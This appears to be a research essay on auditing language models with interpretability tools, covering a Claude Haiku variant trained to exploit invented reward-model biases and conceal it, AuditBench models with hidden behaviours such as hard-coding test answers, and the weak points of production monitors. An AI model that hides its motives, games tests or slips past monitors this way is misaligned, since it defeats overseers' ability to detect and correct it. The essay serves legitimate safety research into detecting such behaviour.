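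The choice between the two readings matters for oversight because developers who want more trustworthy tests might rewrite their prompts until measured awareness drops to zero. If the NLA was detecting a belief, this would be progress. If it was detecting formatting, the model might still suspect a test for other reasons. One way to tell the readings apart would be to compare a student's homework question in exam format with a casual message that the model has good reason to think is a test. The detected state should be stronger for the homework question if it tracks formatting, and stronger for the message if it is a belief about being tested.

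### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent investigate a model with a hidden flaw. Earlier researchers had planted the flaw in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, so the right answer was known this time.

They had first trained the variant on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score an AI system's responses during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the variant to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor wins by discovering that the model has learned about these preferences and exploits them.

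According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the variant's training data succeeded between 12 and 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect a strange habit to the underlying motive, and it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

Claude models filled every role in the experiment, though the researchers took some precautions:

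| Role | Model | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 | The flaw was planted, so the answer was known |
| Verbalizer | Started from the same variant | NLA training used only generic text |
| Auditor | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | It didn't know the paper that introduced the variant |
| Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 | Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules to match |

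The verbalizer's starting point matters most. Because it began as the variant, it had already learned about the invented Oxford study. When a description named the study, the name could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own memory. That memory came from the target model, so a remembered name is still evidence of what the target has learned, but it doesn't show that the target's activations represented reward models when it added chocolate to a recipe.

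One result suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers trained NLAs on a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer were only reproducing memorized information, the choice of layer should have mattered less. But this result also shows how much the researchers' prior knowledge helped. They chose the successful layer because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, and an auditor of a new model would have no such finding to work from.

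A direct check would be to run the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never learned about the study. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model bias, those mentions would be coming from the verbalizer. This worry is reasonable because, in the PersonaQA experiments, Li and colleagues' verbalizer did about as well on a target that had never learned the facts as on one that had.

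The grading rules also gave the verbalizer's words some authority. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the original rules gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause under which a report could win by citing internals in which the model labeled its own behavior as reward-model bias. That is fair when researchers know the label is correct. In an audit of a new model, the same rule would count the verbalizer's use of a category as proof that the category is correct.

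The auditor also had its own expectations. When it could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. It did worse when the researchers also gave it data from the later stages, because it seemed to assume that misalignment comes from those stages and mostly looked there. The auditor's mistake came earlier in the process than that of the astronomers who saw Uranus and recorded it as a star, because its assumption determined which evidence it looked at.

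### AuditBench and the choice of test model

Testing a tool on one model with one planted flaw gives limited evidence of how well the tool works. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model with different tools and could make ten guesses about its behavior.

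The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by using another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, without looking at the target's internals. Tools that do use the model's internals, including activation oracles and SAEs, raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for the easiest group of targets, but made the investigator slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

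The investigator's mistakes also show how a wrong category can enter after a tool has provided useful evidence. One test model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy, a familiar problem in AI safety. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. Its SAE labels mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming, a useful clue, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding and puzzles.

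It also mattered that the summaries came from Petri, a tool whose standard scenarios often give the model a chance to commit sabotage. Investigators that read the summaries tested ideas such as self-preservation, which investigators without them almost never raised. Those with the summaries also questioned the target about a third as often as those without.

Labels sometimes helped a great deal. One test model was skeptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools, 8 of 16 with SAE labels and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. The interpreter, the investigator and the researchers all share the category "regulation", so one would expect labels to work here.

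AuditBench's results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Average success across the tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest kind of test model and 22.2 percent for the hardest. The easiest models had learned from documents that described their behavior, then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The hardest had learned from examples of the behavior, then received the stronger kind. The Haiku variant in the NLA audit had also learned from documents, so it may have been a relatively easy target.

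These differences could arise because some test models show their behavior more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools could still find the quirk much more easily with some training methods than with others.

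The clearest difference involved distillation, in which one model learns from another model's outputs. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly and 16.3 percent in models distilled from them. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces of the unnatural text used to plant the quirk, and that a model trained on another's ordinary answers doesn't pick up these traces. If they are right, some tools have scored well by detecting how researchers planted a behavior.

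The test models had only about a billion parameters, and harmless quirks may differ from real misalignment. Even so, a tool's success on one test model is weak evidence about its success on a model whose flaws nobody planted. Planted behaviors also have names from the start, because researchers have to describe them to train them. A benchmark of this kind can't measure how often an interpreter misses a category that neither it nor the researchers have a word for.

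### Monitors in production

Interpretability tools are moving from occasional audits to routine monitoring. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to research that could help safety work within 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

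The shift is partly a response to models that write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators of recent incidents also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. So demand for these descriptions is growing before researchers know how far to trust them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring cautions that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

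An auditor may read a strange description several times and ask what it means, but a monitor has to use descriptions to make decisions, such as whether to block an action or call a person. If the verbalizer had described Mythos Preview's removal of evidence as "routine cleanup", a monitor looking for signs of concealment might not have raised an alarm.

A monitor can be quite unreliable and still be worth using as a second check, as long as nobody weakens the first check because the monitor exists. If the first check misses 10 percent of problems and the monitor catches half of those, only 5 percent get through. The benefit shrinks if both checks tend to miss the same problems, as they might if related models run them.

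### Interpreters from other families

The most obvious remedy is to use an interpreter from a different company or family of models. This is fairly easy for explainers and scorers, because they read text and any capable model can do the job. It would expose labels that work only for models in one family. But different families make many of the same errors, so their agreement is far from proof that a label is correct.

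Using a different model is much harder with verbalizers. A model from another family must be trained to read the target's activations, and in Li and colleagues' experiments, Ministral read Llama's very badly. An outside organization would also need access to activations, which companies rarely share. Even training a verbalizer for each altered copy of the same model can be impractical, because training one would cost more than the audit, as Torrielli and colleagues note.

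An easier option is to start the verbalizer from a model in the target's family that hasn't had the suspicious training. In the Haiku audit, an NLA that started from the ordinary model would have had no information about the Oxford study, so any mention of reward-model bias would have been much stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully. Such a verbalizer may also avoid the problem of oracles learning to ignore a concept present in all their training examples. But it might lack a word for something that only the altered model has learned.

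### Tests with known answers

Donnelly and colleagues built a test for the disputed case of evaluation awareness. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it believed it was being evaluated, and to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The symbol gives researchers a visible record of a state the model doesn't describe in words.

They also used a control that the Opus 4.6 experiments lacked. The model added the symbol to 99.7 percent of its answers to MMLU questions, but to only 0.1 percent when the researchers told it that the interaction was not an evaluation. The questions and their format stayed the same, so the symbol tracks more than formatting in this model. Telling the model that it was in deployment had little effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

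The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations using simple classifiers, activation oracles, and the Jacobian lens, which converts an activation into likely words. They measured how often each tool rated a random case with the symbol above a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best versions of the three tools had median scores of 0.66, 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets. These figures may be too high, since the researchers picked the best versions from many. They didn't test NLAs.

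In one dataset, prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973. A tool that detected only that word could have looked like an excellent detector of evaluation awareness.

Known answers take a lot of work to produce. Donnelly and colleagues generated 164,470 documents for the first stage of training alone, and they had to check after each stage that the symbol still meant what they intended. They did this for one model, while Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in several different ways.

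The answers also depend on the researchers' categories. The symbol appears mostly in response to signs of a test question, such as a structured answer format. It appears much less often on requests that test whether the model will do something harmful, although the original Qwen sometimes wrote in its reasoning that such requests looked like tests. An interpreter that detected this other kind of suspicion would lose points for it.

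### Human review of samples

People can also check a random sample of labels against the original texts and the target model's behavior. The number they need to check grows quickly as the errors they want to rule out become rarer. If a share $p$ of labels is dangerously wrong, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one,

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

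If an error affects one label in a thousand, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 labels to have a good chance of seeing it. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, and they would still have to recognize the error when they saw it. A reviewer who has never thought of "work that nobody will check" as a category may accept the label "informal drafts" as readily as the scorer did.

What reviewers check matters as much as how many cases they review. In the Opus 4.6 study, people checked whether the grader had interpreted the descriptions correctly, and in the Haiku audit they checked whether it had judged the reports correctly. Both checks come after the verbalizer has produced its wording. Reviewers would be more likely to notice an imported category if they read the texts and formed their own view before seeing the label, as two of the three experts in the DECODE study did. They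 also need to sample cases that the monitor didn't flag, because a falsely reassuring label won't trigger a flag.

To concentrate this effort, Šekrst and Geld propose that reports mark each untested claim about what a state does as a hypothesis. Reports would also give the rate of false claims about the text, which Šekrst and Geld treat as a minimum for the error rate of claims about the model's reasoning. That might be enough for exploratory research, but in a safety audit, a claim about purpose would also have to pass an intervention test before it entered the record.

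This would slow audits, and Šekrst and Geld point out that the best checks are missing for the behaviors that matter most. Researchers can't look up whether a released model believes it is being tested, but they can require the description to predict something. If an auditor reports that a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the auditor should also state how the model will behave without that suspicion, and someone else should test that prediction.
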